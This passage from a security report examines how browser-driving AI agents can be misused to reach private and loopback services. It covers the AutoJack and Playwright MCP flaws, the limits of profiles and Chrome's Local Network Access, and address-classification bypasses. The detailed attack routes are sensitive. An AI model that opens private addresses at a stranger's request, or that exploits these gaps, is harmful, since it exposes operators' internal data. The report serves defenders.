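If AutoGen Studio never checked the origin, the attack would also have worked on a developer who opened the hostile page in an everyday browser while AutoGen Studio was running, at least before Chrome began limiting WebSockets to local addresses. An agent makes the attack easier because it opens addresses that strangers supply. But Microsoft's advice to keep browsing agents off the machine that runs AutoGen Studio would not have been enough to protect a developer who also browsed the web on that machine.

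### Who had the vulnerable code

Microsoft states that the vulnerable WebSocket never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. Microsoft's researchers downloaded version 0.4.2.2, which they call the current release, and found the MCP code in none of its 55 Python files. By this account, only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source on GitHub were exposed.

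The Hacker News downloaded two other builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. These are pre-releases, which Python's installer ignores unless the user asks for them. The two accounts agree that a normal installation gave users the safe version.

The evidence favours The Hacker News's account. The pepy.tech download statistics page for *autogenstudio* lists 0.4.3.dev2, released on 23 July 2025, as the latest version on PyPI. In its article, Microsoft also describes the faulty login check as "in the version on PyPI", although its search of 0.4.2.2 found no mention of the MCP addresses that the check skipped. Pre-releases containing the check would explain the discrepancy.

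Probably few people installed the two pre-releases. Neither was among the eight most downloaded versions in the quarter that pepy.tech covers, and the eighth had about 1,700 downloads. The fix came on 11 March 2026, according to AutoGen's change log, more than seven months after the second pre-release. When The Hacker News published its report in June, both pre-releases were still on PyPI with no fixed package to replace them, so their users had to get the fix from GitHub.

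### A web page that reached the browser-control service

AutoJack used an agent's browser to attack another service. CVE-2025-9611, the DNS rebinding flaw in Playwright's MCP server, instead let a page in somebody's ordinary browser reach the service that controls the agent's browser. The page's author could then direct the agent's browser to a private service and read what it loaded.

GitLab rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, mainly for the disruption an attacker could cause. It rates the possible loss of confidential information as low, which seems mild for a service whose tools return the contents of whatever page the browser opens.

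The fix relies on the Host header, which the browser fills in with the server name from the address. A page's script can't change it. After DNS rebinding, the connection goes to 127.0.0.1, but the header still contains the attacker's domain name. According to Miggo, version 0.0.40 compares the header with a list of allowed hosts, which the operator can change, and returns "403 Forbidden" if the name is not on the list.

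GitLab's advisory describes the flaw as a failure to check the Origin header, which also contains the attacker's domain after rebinding. Checking the Host header is more dependable because the browser treats the hostile page's requests as same-origin, and browsers omit Origin from many same-origin requests but always send Host.

### What a service can check for itself

A Host check would not have stopped AutoJack, because its script connected to `localhost` by name and so sent a correct Host header. Only the Origin header could have shown where the script came from. A service that checks both headers can refuse both attacks, but neither check helps when the controller opens the service directly.

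| What reaches the service | Host header | Origin header | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A WebSocket or POST request from a public page's script | The service's own name | The public page's origin | Origin |
| A request after DNS rebinding | The attacker's domain | The attacker's origin, if the browser sends one | Host, and sometimes Origin |
| The controller opening the service as a page and using it | The service's own name | None, or the service's own origin | Neither |
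| A program other than a browser | Whatever the program sends | Whatever the program sends | Neither |

A simple GET request from another site, such as one for an image, usually has no Origin header either. A service often can't tell which page caused a GET request, so it should never change anything in response to one.

Authentication can stop all four, provided the requester has no valid login or token. It is the only one of these defences that would have kept the visitor's agent from reading the company's status page. Cookie-based logins are weaker, because a browser attaches cookies automatically. If an agent's browser is already signed in to a service, the requester can get in through it. A hostile page may also be able to use a cookie in the browser that loads it, but it can't use a token that the client has to supply with each request unless it knows the token.

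The login check also has to cover every path. According to Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen Studio, WebSocket connections required a token when authentication was on, so developers who read it had good reason to think the MCP WebSocket was safe. If each part of a program makes its own check, one omission opens the service, so it is safer to require a login by default and exempt only pages such as the login form. If an operator can't change the service, Microsoft recommends putting it behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives all its requests and can demand a login before passing them on. The proxy helps only if the browser can't connect to the service directly.

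Microsoft also advises running AutoGen Studio only on loopback and blocking outside connections to its port with a firewall rule. These measures keep other machines out but don't stop a browser on the same machine from connecting.

Refusing to take commands from request parameters limits the harm when the other checks fail. If AutoGen Studio had let callers choose only from a list of developer-approved programs, the hostile page could still have connected, but it could not have started the calculator or any other program outside the list. The list also has to restrict arguments, since an approved program such as a command shell will run any command passed to it as an argument.

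## Why a separate browser profile does not limit network access

A browser with an empty profile can still connect to every service its machine can reach, because a profile separates only what the browser stores. An operator who can't add a login to every private service might instead give the agent its own profile to make the browser safer. OpenClaw does this by default and calls the result a "safe, isolated surface for agent automation". The separate profile does keep the agent out of the operator's accounts.

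### What profiles separate and what they share

A browser profile holds cookies, including those that keep the user logged in, as well as history, extensions, settings and data stored by websites. It also records permissions, such as which sites may use the camera. A new profile starts with none of this.

Chromium's *Life of a URLRequest*, a guide for developers new to the browser's networking code, explains how a profile affects a request. Each profile has its own cookies, its own cache of downloaded files and its own pool of open connections. A single component, the network service, handles requests for all of them. When a page asks for a web address, the network service works roughly as follows:

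1. It attaches any cookies the profile has for that site.
2. It looks for a saved copy in the profile's cache.
3. If it finds none, it looks for an idle connection to the server in the profile's pool.
4. If there is no idle connection either, it looks up the server's name and opens a new one.

An empty profile has no cookies, saved copies or idle connections, so its first request to any site goes to step 4. The new connection leaves from the same machine that every other profile uses.

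Profiles mostly share name resolution too. According to Chromium's *Chrome Host Resolution*, each profile caches its own recent lookups, but one resolver generally serves the whole browser. That resolver uses the system's DNS settings and the hosts file, a list of names and addresses kept on the machine. An internal name that resolves in one profile should therefore resolve in the others.

The operating system provides the network interfaces, the routes that decide which interface a packet leaves by, and loopback. Chrome profiles share all of these, so `localhost` leads to the same services from every profile. OpenClaw's dedicated profile has its own data directory and runs as a separate browser, but it still relies on the same operating system. To change what that browser can reach, the operator has to change its network, for example by moving it to a container with its own network or to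 another machine.

### Incognito windows and browser contexts

An incognito window uses a temporary profile that Chrome doesn't save to disk. Google's *Browse in Incognito mode* explains that Chrome doesn't sign the user in to websites there and deletes the session's cookies once the user has closed all incognito windows. Google also warns that an employer, school or internet provider may still see what the user does. This is possible because the traffic takes its usual route through their network, and the browser can still reach the private services by that route.

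Automation tools create similar profiles. Playwright's *Isolation* describes browser contexts as "incognito-like profiles", and one browser can run many of them. They are designed for software testing, where a login left over from one test could spoil the next. A tester can also use two contexts to sign in to a site as an administrator and as an ordinary user at the same time.

When developers create a context with Chromium's CDP command, they can give it its own proxy, and Playwright offers the same option. If they don't set a proxy, the context uses the browser's usual connection. The CDP command also lets developers list websites that will have unlimited cross-origin access, which can make a context less restricted than an ordinary window.

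Contexts are also a weak barrier against hostile pages. Playwright's *Networking and Security* tells users never to browse untrusted sites with Playwright, because a page can escape its context and run code on the machine. That code might then read other profiles' files. Many agents use Playwright to browse the open web, so their operators are presumably ignoring this advice.

### The same pages opened from two profiles

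Suppose the company with the status page at 10.0.0.20 also has a payroll site at 10.0.0.30, which requires a login. An employee's office computer has two browser profiles. The employee uses one every day and is signed in to the payroll site in that profile. An agent uses the other, which is empty.

The status page looks the same in both profiles because it doesn't require a login. The payroll site checks for a login cookie. It returns the employee's pay records to the employee's profile, which sends one, and the login form to the agent's profile, which has none.

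| Page | Employee's profile, office computer | Empty profile, same computer | Empty profile, computer outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status page, no login | Status page | Status page | No connection |
| Payroll site, login required | Pay records | Login form | No connection |

An incognito window or a new browser context on the office computer would give the same results as the empty profile. Changing the profile affects access only to the payroll site, but moving the browser outside the network blocks access to both pages.

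Even without logging in, a requester can learn from the login form that the payroll site exists, and often what software it runs on. A browser with an empty profile may also get past some logins, because some companies let browsers sign in to internal sites automatically with the employee's Windows account, which belongs to the operating system rather than the browser profile.

### Local Mess

In June 2025 researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex had used loopback to identify Android users, even when those users browsed in incognito mode. They called the discovery Local Mess, and Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridges to Self*, give the full account. Meta's method relied on the Meta Pixel, an advertising script that millions of websites include:

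1. The Facebook or Instagram app listened on loopback ports in the background. According to van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, it did so only if the user had logged in to the app.
2. The user opened a website containing the Meta Pixel in the phone's browser. The script put its tracking cookie into a connection request made with WebRTC, a browser feature designed for video calls.
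3. The browser sent the request to 127.0.0.1, and the app read the cookie from it.
4. The app forwarded the cookie to Meta's servers, which could then link the visit to the user's account.

Incognito mode gave the user a new cookie with no connection to earlier browsing, but the script passed it to an app that knew who the user was. Clearing cookies failed for the same reason, and a VPN did not help because loopback traffic never leaves the phone.

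In Yandex's version, the apps also sent device identifiers, including the Android advertising ID, back to the script on the page, which passed them to Yandex's servers. Yandex's scripts had connected to its apps over loopback since 2017, and Meta's had done so since September 2024. In April 2025, Vlummens and colleagues visited the 100,000 most popular websites from the United States with a crawler imitating an Android phone. They found 17,368 sites making WebRTC connections to loopback, 99% of them because of Meta. Both companies stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers publicly disclosed the practice.

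The researchers also tested Android's work profiles, which keep an employer's apps and data apart from personal ones. Loopback connections between a browser and an app worked across the two profiles without restriction. The researchers used their own test apps, so the result doesn't show that Meta or Yandex tracked anyone between profiles. Android's separation is stricter than Chrome's because it covers whole apps as well as browser data, but it still didn't block loopback connections.

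Meta and Yandex wrote both the scripts and the cooperating apps described in Local Mess, so Local Mess doesn't show that a web page can read arbitrary local services. The same-origin policy would usually stop a script from reading an uncooperative service's reply, but it doesn't stop the controller of a remotely driven browser. Since October 2025, Chrome has also asked for permission before a public site can contact loopback with ordinary web requests, a safeguard that van Ieperen tested for gaps.

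### What a separate profile protects

A separate profile is still worth having because it protects the operator's accounts. Trail of Bits got agents to leak data from a site where the user was logged in. The attack worked because the agents reused the user's cookies, and an agent without them would have reached a login page.

Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's browsing tools in a separate browser for this reason. The separation also keeps the agent from adding to the user's history or changing which accounts the user is signed in to. But the agent then can't use the services where the user is already logged in, and using them is much of the appeal of such agents. The user can log in again in the agent's browser, but this is less convenient and gives the agent access to that account.

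Profiles also accumulate cookies and logins with use. Playwright's *Profile & State* explains that its server for AI models keeps both between sessions by default, in a different profile for each project. In isolated mode, each session starts with a new profile, though the operator can load saved logins from a file. On macOS, OpenClaw can copy chosen cookies from a personal browser into a separate agent profile. OpenClaw advises turning off browser sync and password managers in the agent's profile where possible, since either could bring in the user's passwords.

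OpenClaw's block on private addresses is a separate setting. If the operator turns it off, the agent can open the status page from its dedicated profile.

### Chrome's limit on debugging the default profile

Google has used separate data directories to protect stored logins from malware. In 2024 it began encrypting Chrome's cookies in a way that made them harder to steal from disk. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that thieves increasingly turned to Chrome's remote-debugging feature to get the cookies from the browser itself.

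Chrome 136 closed this route by ignoring either of its two remote-debugging switches unless the user also specifies a data directory other than the default one. Chrome encrypts the data in the other directory with a different key, so a browser started there can't decrypt the user's everyday cookies. Google released Chrome 136 on 29 April 2025 (Google, *Chrome 136*, 2025) and applied the limit on Windows, Linux and macOS. Chrome for Testing, a version made for automation, is exempt.

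A browser started with a new, empty data directory lacks the developer's usual extensions. JetBrains' support page *Javascript Debugger* suggests saving the preferred browser data in a custom directory and using that directory for debugging. A developer who then signs in to accounts there exposes those logins to the debugger again.

The new rule does not restrict where the browser can connect. An agent's browser started with a custom directory complies with the rule and can still open the company's status page.

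### Attaching to a browser already in use

Some tasks need the user's own logins, such as fixing a web page that appears only after signing in. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) introduced a way for agents to attach to a running Chrome for such tasks. The user must first turn on remote debugging in Chrome's settings. Each time Google's MCP server requests a debugging session, Chrome prompts the user to allow it, and a banner stays on screen while the session is active. These measures prevent malware from attaching unnoticed, but the user approves the whole session rather than particular sites.

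In the payroll example, attaching switches the agent from the empty profile to the employee's, so it can now read the pay records as well as the status page, which it could already read. If the employee can edit those records, the agent can too, and the payroll site would log the changes under the employee's name. Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* recommends attaching through a browser extension to skip single sign-on and two-factor login. Where a company uses single sign-on, one existing session may give the agent access to many internal sites.

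The agent can also access tabs that are already open. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* describes listing those tabs and taking a text snapshot of one. If the employee has left the payroll site open, the agent can read it without navigating, so a check that runs only on navigation would miss it. OpenClaw's browser panel applies its navigation rules to open tabs as well, and hides the addresses of any it blocks.

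Attaching to a user's browser on another machine can also change the agent's network access. An agent on a rented server can attach to Chrome on an employee's laptop through OpenClaw's node host. It can then open whatever the laptop can reach, including services on the laptop's loopback and, if the laptop is connected to the office, the status page. An empty profile on the laptop would give the agent the same network access without the logins.

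OpenClaw's protections may also be weaker in a browser it didn't start. Before launching its own Chrome, OpenClaw tries to turn off the feature that opens connections in advance, because Chrome could otherwise connect to an address that OpenClaw was about to block. It can't take this pre-launch step when it attaches to a browser that is already running.

The agent can attach while the user is away from the computer. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* recommends a browser extension for people who send their agent instructions from a phone. The extension controls the signed-in Chrome without using the remote-debugging port, so Chrome doesn't show the permission prompt. During setup, the user can let the agent control all ordinary tabs or only a selected group. OpenClaw recommends all tabs for a personal browser, which seems to conflict with its advice to keep agents out of personal profiles. If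 the user selects a group, the agent can't read the other tabs, but tabs in the group still use the profile's cookies at any site they open.

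## Chrome's Local Network Access permission and what it leaves open

Chrome's Local Network Access (LNA) permission restricts where a browser can connect, which a separate profile does not. Since version 142, a public website has needed the user's permission before its scripts can contact loopback or the local network. This blocks many of the background requests a hostile page could make from an agent's browser. It doesn't stop the agent from opening a private address in a tab, which is the simplest way to read a private service.

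### How Chrome decides whether to ask

WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft specification from a community group that develops new web features, divides IP addresses into three spaces. From least to most public, they are loopback, local and public. The local space includes the private ranges and the 169.254 range, and any address that is neither loopback nor local counts as public.

The browser records the space of the address each page came from. When the page makes a request, the check runs roughly as follows:

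1. The browser connects to the destination and works out which space its address is in.
2. If the destination is at least as public as the page, the request goes ahead.
3. If the destination is less public, the page must be secure, which usually means that it loaded over HTTPS. A request from an insecure page fails without a prompt.
4. If the user has already allowed or blocked the site, the browser applies that decision. Otherwise it asks.

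When a script on a public HTTPS page tries to fetch something from 127.0.0.1, Chrome asks the user for permission because a public page is contacting a loopback address. If the user refuses, the local service never receives the request. If the user agrees, the same-origin policy still applies, and the script can read the reply only if the service permits it. LNA therefore restricts the sending of requests, which the same-origin policy mostly doesn't. A script on the visitor's page could no longer restart the company's billing system with a background POST request unless someone had given the page permission.

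Chrome doesn't ask for permission when a loopback page requests a local address, because local addresses count as more public than loopback. For example, if a developer opens an unfinished website at 127.0.0.1, its script can request the status page at 10.0.0.20 without a prompt. WICG reasons that software on the user's machine already has the most privileged position on the network. This is convenient for developers, but if the site runs a stranger's script, that script can contact the status page too.

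The draft requires permission when a page on the local network contacts loopback, but sources disagree on whether Chrome enforces this. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list such requests among those restricted. But in the discussion of Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for service-worker navigation, a notice developers post before releasing a feature, an engineer working on LNA wrote that Chrome did not enforce the rule. A note in the draft supports this, so a hostile page on an internal server could probably still contact loopback without a prompt.

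Chrome checks the address it has connected to, so a public name that resolves to 127.0.0.1 counts as loopback. This also defeats ordinary DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's page loads from a public address and later sends a request to a private one. If the page loaded over HTTP, the request fails because the page isn't secure. If it loaded over HTTPS, the certificate mismatch already stops the attack.

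The classification has a weakness on networks that use public addresses internally, as many IPv6 networks do. Even if a firewall blocks outside access to those machines, the algorithm counts them as public, so a website can contact them without a prompt. The draft lets administrators reclassify addresses, and Chrome 146 added a policy for doing so.

### Why it replaced Private Network Access

Under Google's earlier design, Private Network Access (PNA), Chrome would send a private server a preflight request before a public page could contact it, and the server had to reply with headers that allowed the contact. Van Ieperen notes that this caused compatibility problems. PNA also would not have stopped Local Mess, because the apps that Meta and Yandex had listening on loopback could have sent those headers.

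Google paused PNA and moved the decision to the user. Someone sitting at a laptop may know whether a website has a good reason to contact their printer, and the printer needs no new software. The change suits remotely driven browsers less well. Under PNA, the browser would have blocked the request to the status page by default, whether or not anyone was watching, because the page doesn't send the required headers.

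### What the permission covers

Thompson (2025) announced Local Network Access (LNA) for Chrome 141 in *Intent to Ship*, then delayed it to Chrome 142 because of a bug affecting some Wi-Fi login pages on Android. The first version covered `fetch` requests, navigation inside frames, and subresources (the images, scripts and other files a page loads).

Chrome 145 split the permission into `local-network`, which covers local addresses, and `loopback-network`, which covers the user's own machine (Chao, 2026, *Intent to Ship*). A user can now let a website contact a printer without letting it contact programs on the laptop. The old name, `local-network-access`, still works as an alias.

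Chromium postponed adding WebSockets to LNA from Chrome 144 to 147, citing the holidays and concerns from enterprises, and extended a temporary exemption for sites without HTTPS to version 152. According to Google's release notes for Chrome 147, LNA now covers WebSockets and WebTransport, a newer kind of two-way connection. The kind of WebSocket connection used in AutoJack therefore now needs permission.

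Developers have since closed some smaller gaps. For example, websites could have avoided the LNA check by using Background Fetch, which lets a site download files in the background. Chrome now applies the same check there, according to Chrome Platform Status, Google's feature tracker.

| Request from a public page to a private address | Does Chrome require permission? |
|---|---|
| `fetch`, images, scripts and other subresources | Yes, since Chrome 142 |
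| Navigation inside a frame | Yes, since Chrome 142; since 147 if a service worker starts it |
| WebSocket or WebTransport | Yes, since Chrome 147 |
| Background Fetch | Yes, since autumn 2026 |
| WebRTC | Probably |
| Navigation of a whole tab or window | No |

It is unclear whether the permission covers WebRTC, the video-call feature that Meta used in Local Mess, because the evidence is second-hand. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, lists it among the connections covered. Jamf, a company that sells device-management software, says it was added in Chrome 146. Google's notes for Chrome 147 mention only WebSockets and WebTransport as additions.

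The check has also had at least one security flaw. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026), a crafted web page could bypass LNA's navigation restrictions in Chrome versions before 147.0.7727.55. Chromium rated the flaw medium severity. The description resembles the service-worker gap in the table, which Chromium closed in the same major version, but Red Hat's record doesn't connect the two. An operator should update an agent's browser to 147.0.7727.55 or later.

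### Opening a private address in a tab

Chrome does not apply LNA when a page loads in a whole tab or window, which is called main-frame navigation. While reviewing the first release, another Chromium developer asked whether people could still open their router's settings page without a prompt, and Thompson confirmed that they could. Chromium's February 2026 announcement on service-worker navigation states that "Chrome does not currently enforce any LNA restrictions on main frame navigations."

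The gap was probably still open in late 2026. The later extensions, to WebSockets, WebTransport and Background Fetch, do not cover main frames, and Microsoft's documentation for Edge, which is built on Chromium, reports no current plans to restrict them. Google had once intended to go further, and its *Private Network Access* describes how PNA would block some navigation requests and show an error page, from which the user could reload and allow the request.

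The exception is sensible for a person who types a router's address, since they want to see the router. But it also applies to a remotely driven browser, so the visitor can still ask the company's agent to open the status page, and Chrome will load it without a prompt.

The exception also covers redirects, new windows and forms on a public page, so a form could still send the "Restart billing" request. WICG acknowledges that attackers can use navigation to send forged requests, "albeit with less subtlety" than with background requests. A person looking at the screen might notice the navigation, but nobody is watching when the browser is headless.

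Van Ieperen also mentions a new DNS rebinding attack that uses main-frame navigation to bypass LNA. He learned of it near the end of his research and had not verified it. The attack opens a new window, which a user might notice but an agent's operator might not.

WICG suggests that extending the check to main frames may be worthwhile, especially for popup windows that the opening page can control. This would help against hostile pages, but it probably wouldn't stop a controller from opening a private address directly. LNA compares the destination with the page that made the request, and a navigation command from the controller is like an address typed by a user, in that no public page makes the request. To prevent this, Chromium would have to restrict the command itself, which developers rely on to test websites on their own machines.

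### What a page can send before the prompt

In the draft, the browser makes the LNA check after connecting but before sending the page's request. Van Ieperen found that a page could use this order to pass a short message to a program on the same machine.

The first message of an encrypted connection normally includes the requested site's name in readable form. Van Ieperen had a public page open an encrypted connection to a local program that didn't support encryption. The connection failed, so Chrome never reached the LNA check and showed no prompt. But the program had already received the name, and the domain's owner could have put an identifier in it. The method worked in Chromium 144 on Linux and Chrome 144 on Android. A test version of Firefox 149 did show a prompt, but the message got through even when the user refused.

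The leak goes only one way and needs a program waiting for the message. It could bring back tracking like Local Mess, but it doesn't let a website read a status page. An attacker would rarely have a cooperating program on the server that runs a company's agent, so the leak matters less for remotely driven browsers than the main-frame gap does.

Van Ieperen recommends making the check before encryption begins. WICG plans to make it even earlier, before the browser connects. Chromium already does this for WebTransport, according to the discussion of Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for that feature. Van Ieperen also tried several unusual ways of writing loopback addresses, including one that had once bypassed PNA. LNA recognised the ones that lead to loopback.

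### Why websites contact local addresses

To find out how often websites make local requests, van Ieperen visited 45,000 of the most popular sites with Chrome 143, using servers in New York. The crawler recorded:

| Destination written in the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| Address beginning with 127 | 520 |
| Address beginning with 10 | 54 |
| `localhost` | 28 |
| Name ending in `.local` | 1 |
| Any other private range | 0 |

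All 520 requests in the first row went to 127.0.0.1. All 54 in the second came from one Colombian government site, which tried to load images from a private server, evidently by mistake. Some other sites contacted loopback through public names that resolve to 127.0.0.1, and those requests aren't in the table.

Most of the requests had one of three causes. Some sites were looking for their own app on the visitor's machine, often to help with logging in. Some still contained addresses that their developers had used for testing. Others checked which ports were open on the machine to try to detect bots.

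The bot detection targets browsers like the ones agents use. Several sites tried port 9222, presumably to check whether software was controlling the browser through CDP. A similar earlier crawl, with data from 2020 and 2021, found no requests to that port. Current versions of Chrome block these probes when LNA is on and permission has not been granted.

Operators can probably refuse all local network access requests without losing much. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for WebSockets puts WebSocket connections to local addresses at roughly 0.1% of page loads, a figure that fraud and abuse detection probably inflates. An agent's server is also unlikely to have the apps that websites try to connect to. The main exception is an agent attached to an employee's own browser, where a company login may depend on an authentication app on the laptop.

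Van Ieperen's crawl used only Linux machines, so it may have missed fraud-detection requests, which the earlier crawl had found only on Windows. The crawler also did not present itself as a phone, so it may have missed sites that look for Android apps.

### When nobody answers the prompt

Van Ieperen worries that users who see too many prompts will start approving all of them. A remotely driven browser usually has nobody to approve or refuse a prompt, so the outcome depends on how the operator has set up the browser.

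By default, an automated Chrome browser refuses requests that need LNA permission. Developers running Playwright tests discovered this in September 2025, when a preview version of Playwright included a Chromium build that enforced LNA. Their test site needed login settings from an internal server. Chrome would have shown a person a prompt, but in the automated browser it refused the request and the tests broke. Refusal is the right result for an agent that browses the open web.

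Local requests from service workers fail for a similar reason, even when a person is present. These requests need permission in advance (Google, 2025) because service workers run outside any page, so Chrome has no window in which to show the prompt.

A controller can also use CDP to grant a site the permission before Chrome asks for it, and company administrators can do the same through Chrome's policies. Thompson notes that a policy value of `*` allows local requests from every website, as before LNA. An operator whose agent needs local requests from one site should name only that site, and should grant only the local or the loopback permission if one is enough. Administrators can also use another policy to block sites, so that Chrome refuses their local requests without asking.

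Operators can turn the check off entirely by disabling the `LocalNetworkAccessChecks` feature when they launch Chromium. Launch settings copied from a testing project may already do this. Google also warns that using the policy for reclassifying addresses to mark every address as public is equivalent to disabling LNA.

The agent's browser may also be too old to enforce LNA fully. Chromium versions before 142 don't enforce it by default, and versions 142 to 146 don't check WebSockets. Each Playwright release installs a particular browser build, so an agent that uses an old Playwright also has an old Chromium. An employee's own Chrome may update itself while the agent's browser on a server stays on the same version for a year.

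Browsers inside other apps need a separate check. Thompson explains that Android WebView, the component that displays web pages in Android apps, always grants the permission because it can't let apps handle new permission types. Firefox first introduced its own version of LNA to users who had its tracking protection turned on. WebKit, Safari's engine, was further behind. Gower (2026) proposed adding the basic check there in July 2026, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*. Playwright can control versions of all three engines, so switching an agent from Chromium to another engine may remove the protection.

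If an agent attaches to a browser that someone is using, the prompt may appear on that person's screen. The prompt names the website but doesn't indicate that an agent opened the site, so the person has little basis for a decision. Any permission the person gave a site earlier may still apply, unless the agent has a new profile.

### When a proxy looks up the name

LNA needs the destination's IP address, which the browser may not have when it uses a forward proxy. The browser often sends the proxy a hostname and lets the proxy look up the destination's address, so the browser has only the proxy's own address.

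Google's release notes describe the policy for reclassifying addresses as "useful for certain VPN and proxy setups", but they don't explain how Chrome classifies a destination when the proxy resolves its name. If Chrome used the proxy's address for every site, or treated any address it didn't know as public, a public page and the company's status page would appear to be in the same address space, and Chrome would not request permission.

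Network software can also cause unnecessary prompts. Jamf sells a service that gives employees access to company applications through an encrypted tunnel, and Chrome can misclassify the tunnel's addresses as local. Users then see LNA prompts for ordinary work sites. An administrator can fix this by reclassifying those addresses as public, though Chrome will then let other websites contact them without a prompt.

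An operator who sends an agent's traffic through a proxy should therefore not rely on LNA to recognise private destinations. The proxy has the destination address before it connects, so it is better placed to refuse the connection.

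## Checking the destination before and after navigation

Before an agent's browser opens an address, the control software can test whether it leads somewhere private and refuse if it does. This check would have stopped the visitor who asked the company's agent to open the status page at 10.0.0.20, a navigation that Chrome's Local Network Access permission allows. It takes little code and no change to the network. But the control software can test only the addresses it receives, and the browser may end up at a different one.

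### The check step by step

A thorough check of one web address works roughly as follows:

1. Parse the address with the browser's own rules. Refuse it if parsing fails.
2. Refuse every protocol except http and https. This excludes file addresses, which would open files on the machine's disk.
3. Compare the hostname with the operator's lists of blocked and allowed names.
4. If the host is a name, look up all its IP addresses, both IPv4 and IPv6. Refuse if the lookup fails.
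5. Convert each IP address to a standard form and find the range it belongs to.
6. Refuse if any of them is loopback, private or reserved for some other special use.
7. Give the browser the parsed address instead of the original text.

The tool in CVE-2026-81093 stopped after the second step. According to INCIBE, its `isValidHttpUrl` function did not check the hostname or the IP address it resolved to.

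Parsing matters because two programs can interpret the same web address differently. For example, browsers treat anything before an @ sign in the host part as login information, and they silently drop tabs and line breaks. A checker with simpler rules may approve one host while the browser opens another. JavaScript's built-in URL class follows the same standard as browsers, but the parsers in many other languages don't. The last step also helps because it leaves the browser no ambiguous text to interpret.

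The checker has to look at every IP address a hostname resolves to, because the browser may connect to any of them. If the first fails, the browser may try the next. A checker that looks at only one could approve a name that has both a public and a private address.

Nous Research's *Security* explains that Hermes Agent, the AI company's open-source agent, blocks a destination when its DNS lookup fails. This is the cautious choice, but on a network where only the proxy can look up outside names, it would block every website.

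### Working out whether an address is private

Engineers usually write a range of addresses with a slash. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, eight for each of its four numbers. The range 172.16.0.0/12 contains every address whose first 12 bits match those of 172.16.0.0. Those are all eight bits of the first number and the first four bits of the second.

| Address | First number in binary | Second number in binary | In 172.16.0.0/12? |
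|---|---|---|---|
| 172.16.0.0 | 10101100 | **0001**0000 | Yes, the first address |
| 172.20.5.9 | 10101100 | **0001**0100 | Yes |
| 172.31.255.255 | 10101100 | **0001**1111 | Yes, the last address |
| 172.32.0.1 | 10101100 | **0010**0000 | No |

The address 172.20.5.9 is private, while 172.32.0.1 is public. A developer who compares addresses as text instead of bits will probably get this wrong. Blocking every address that starts with "172." also blocks public websites, and blocking only those that start with "172.16." lets 172.20.5.9 through.

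The comparison works only if the address is in a standard form, and browsers accept several others. One is a single decimal number, which for 172.20.5.9 is 172 × 256³ + 20 × 256² + 5 × 256 + 9, or 2,886,993,161. A checker that recognizes only four numbers separated by dots may treat this as a hostname. The browser's parser converts it to the usual form, so a checker that parses addresses the same way avoids this mistake.

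IPv6 adds another difficulty. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, enough to contain a whole IPv4 address, and several methods of connecting the two kinds of network put one inside the other. In hexadecimal, 172.20.5.9 is `ac14:0509`, which appears in these forms:

| IPv6 form | 172.20.5.9 in that form |
|---|---|
| IPv4-mapped | `::ffff:ac14:509` |
| NAT64 | `64:ff9b::ac14:509` |
| 6to4 | `2002:ac14:509::` |

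None of these falls in a private IPv6 range, so a classifier that checks only those ranges may label them public. It should also extract and classify the embedded IPv4 address, or reject such forms. Some of them work only on networks with the right translation equipment, but the checker usually can't detect whether a network has it.

OpenClaw missed one of these forms, ISATAP. OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* describes how OpenClaw's fetching tools could accept an internal address written that way. OpenClaw added ISATAP to its classifier in version 2026.2.19.

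### The special-use ranges OpenClaw missed

Public websites should never use certain other ranges either. A classifier needs at least these IPv4 ranges in addition to loopback and the three private ones:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local addresses, including the usual cloud metadata address |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Shared addresses inside internet providers' networks; some VPNs also use them |
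| 198.18.0.0/15 | Speed tests of network equipment |
| 0.0.0.0/8 | "This network"; on Linux and macOS, connecting to 0.0.0.0 usually reaches the same machine |
| 224.0.0.0/4 | Multicast, which delivers one packet to many machines |
| 240.0.0.0/4 | Reserved |

The second row is important for agents because Tailscale, a popular VPN, gives its users' machines addresses in 100.64.0.0/10, and OpenClaw recommends making its gateway and node hosts reachable only over Tailscale. A check that skipped this range would expose machines that users had put on Tailscale to protect them.

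In early 2026, OpenClaw's `isPrivateIpv4()` function covered only a narrow set of private ranges and missed several special-use ones, so a request to 198.18.0.1, for example, passed the check, according to OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026). The flaw affected `web_fetch`, which fetches pages without opening them in the browser. Version 2026.2.22 fixed it.

The practical danger was probably small, because few networks run services at such addresses and the attacker also needed OpenClaw's machine to have a route to them. OpenClaw called the severity low, but the published scores under version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) differ. OSV's copy of the advisory gives the flaw 6.9 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32019* (2026) gives it 2.3.

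OpenClaw's developers also merged several range checks into one classifier that the gateway, the browser and the Tailscale code all use. One classifier is easier to correct than several, but a mistake in it affects everything that uses it. On 31 March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-g86v-f9qv-rh6m* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's classifier treated four special-use IPv6 ranges as public.

A developer can avoid most of these omissions by starting from the official registries of special-purpose addresses, which record whether each range is globally reachable. The checker then refuses every range that isn't, even if the developer can't think of a service that might be there.

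A complete list can block harmless traffic, though. Some local proxies answer every DNS query with a made-up address from 198.18.0.0/15 and work out the real destination later. On a machine with such a proxy, Hermes's check classifies every website as internal and blocks it. Nous Research lets the operator exempt the proxy's range, but Hermes ignores any exemption that overlaps loopback, private or metadata addresses.

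### Blocking private addresses or allowing only named sites

A blocklist lets the browser go anywhere except the listed destinations, while an allowlist lets it go only to the listed ones. With an allowlist, overlooking an address range therefore does little harm. The check would refuse 198.18.0.1 even if the developer had never heard of its range, because the operator would not have listed it.

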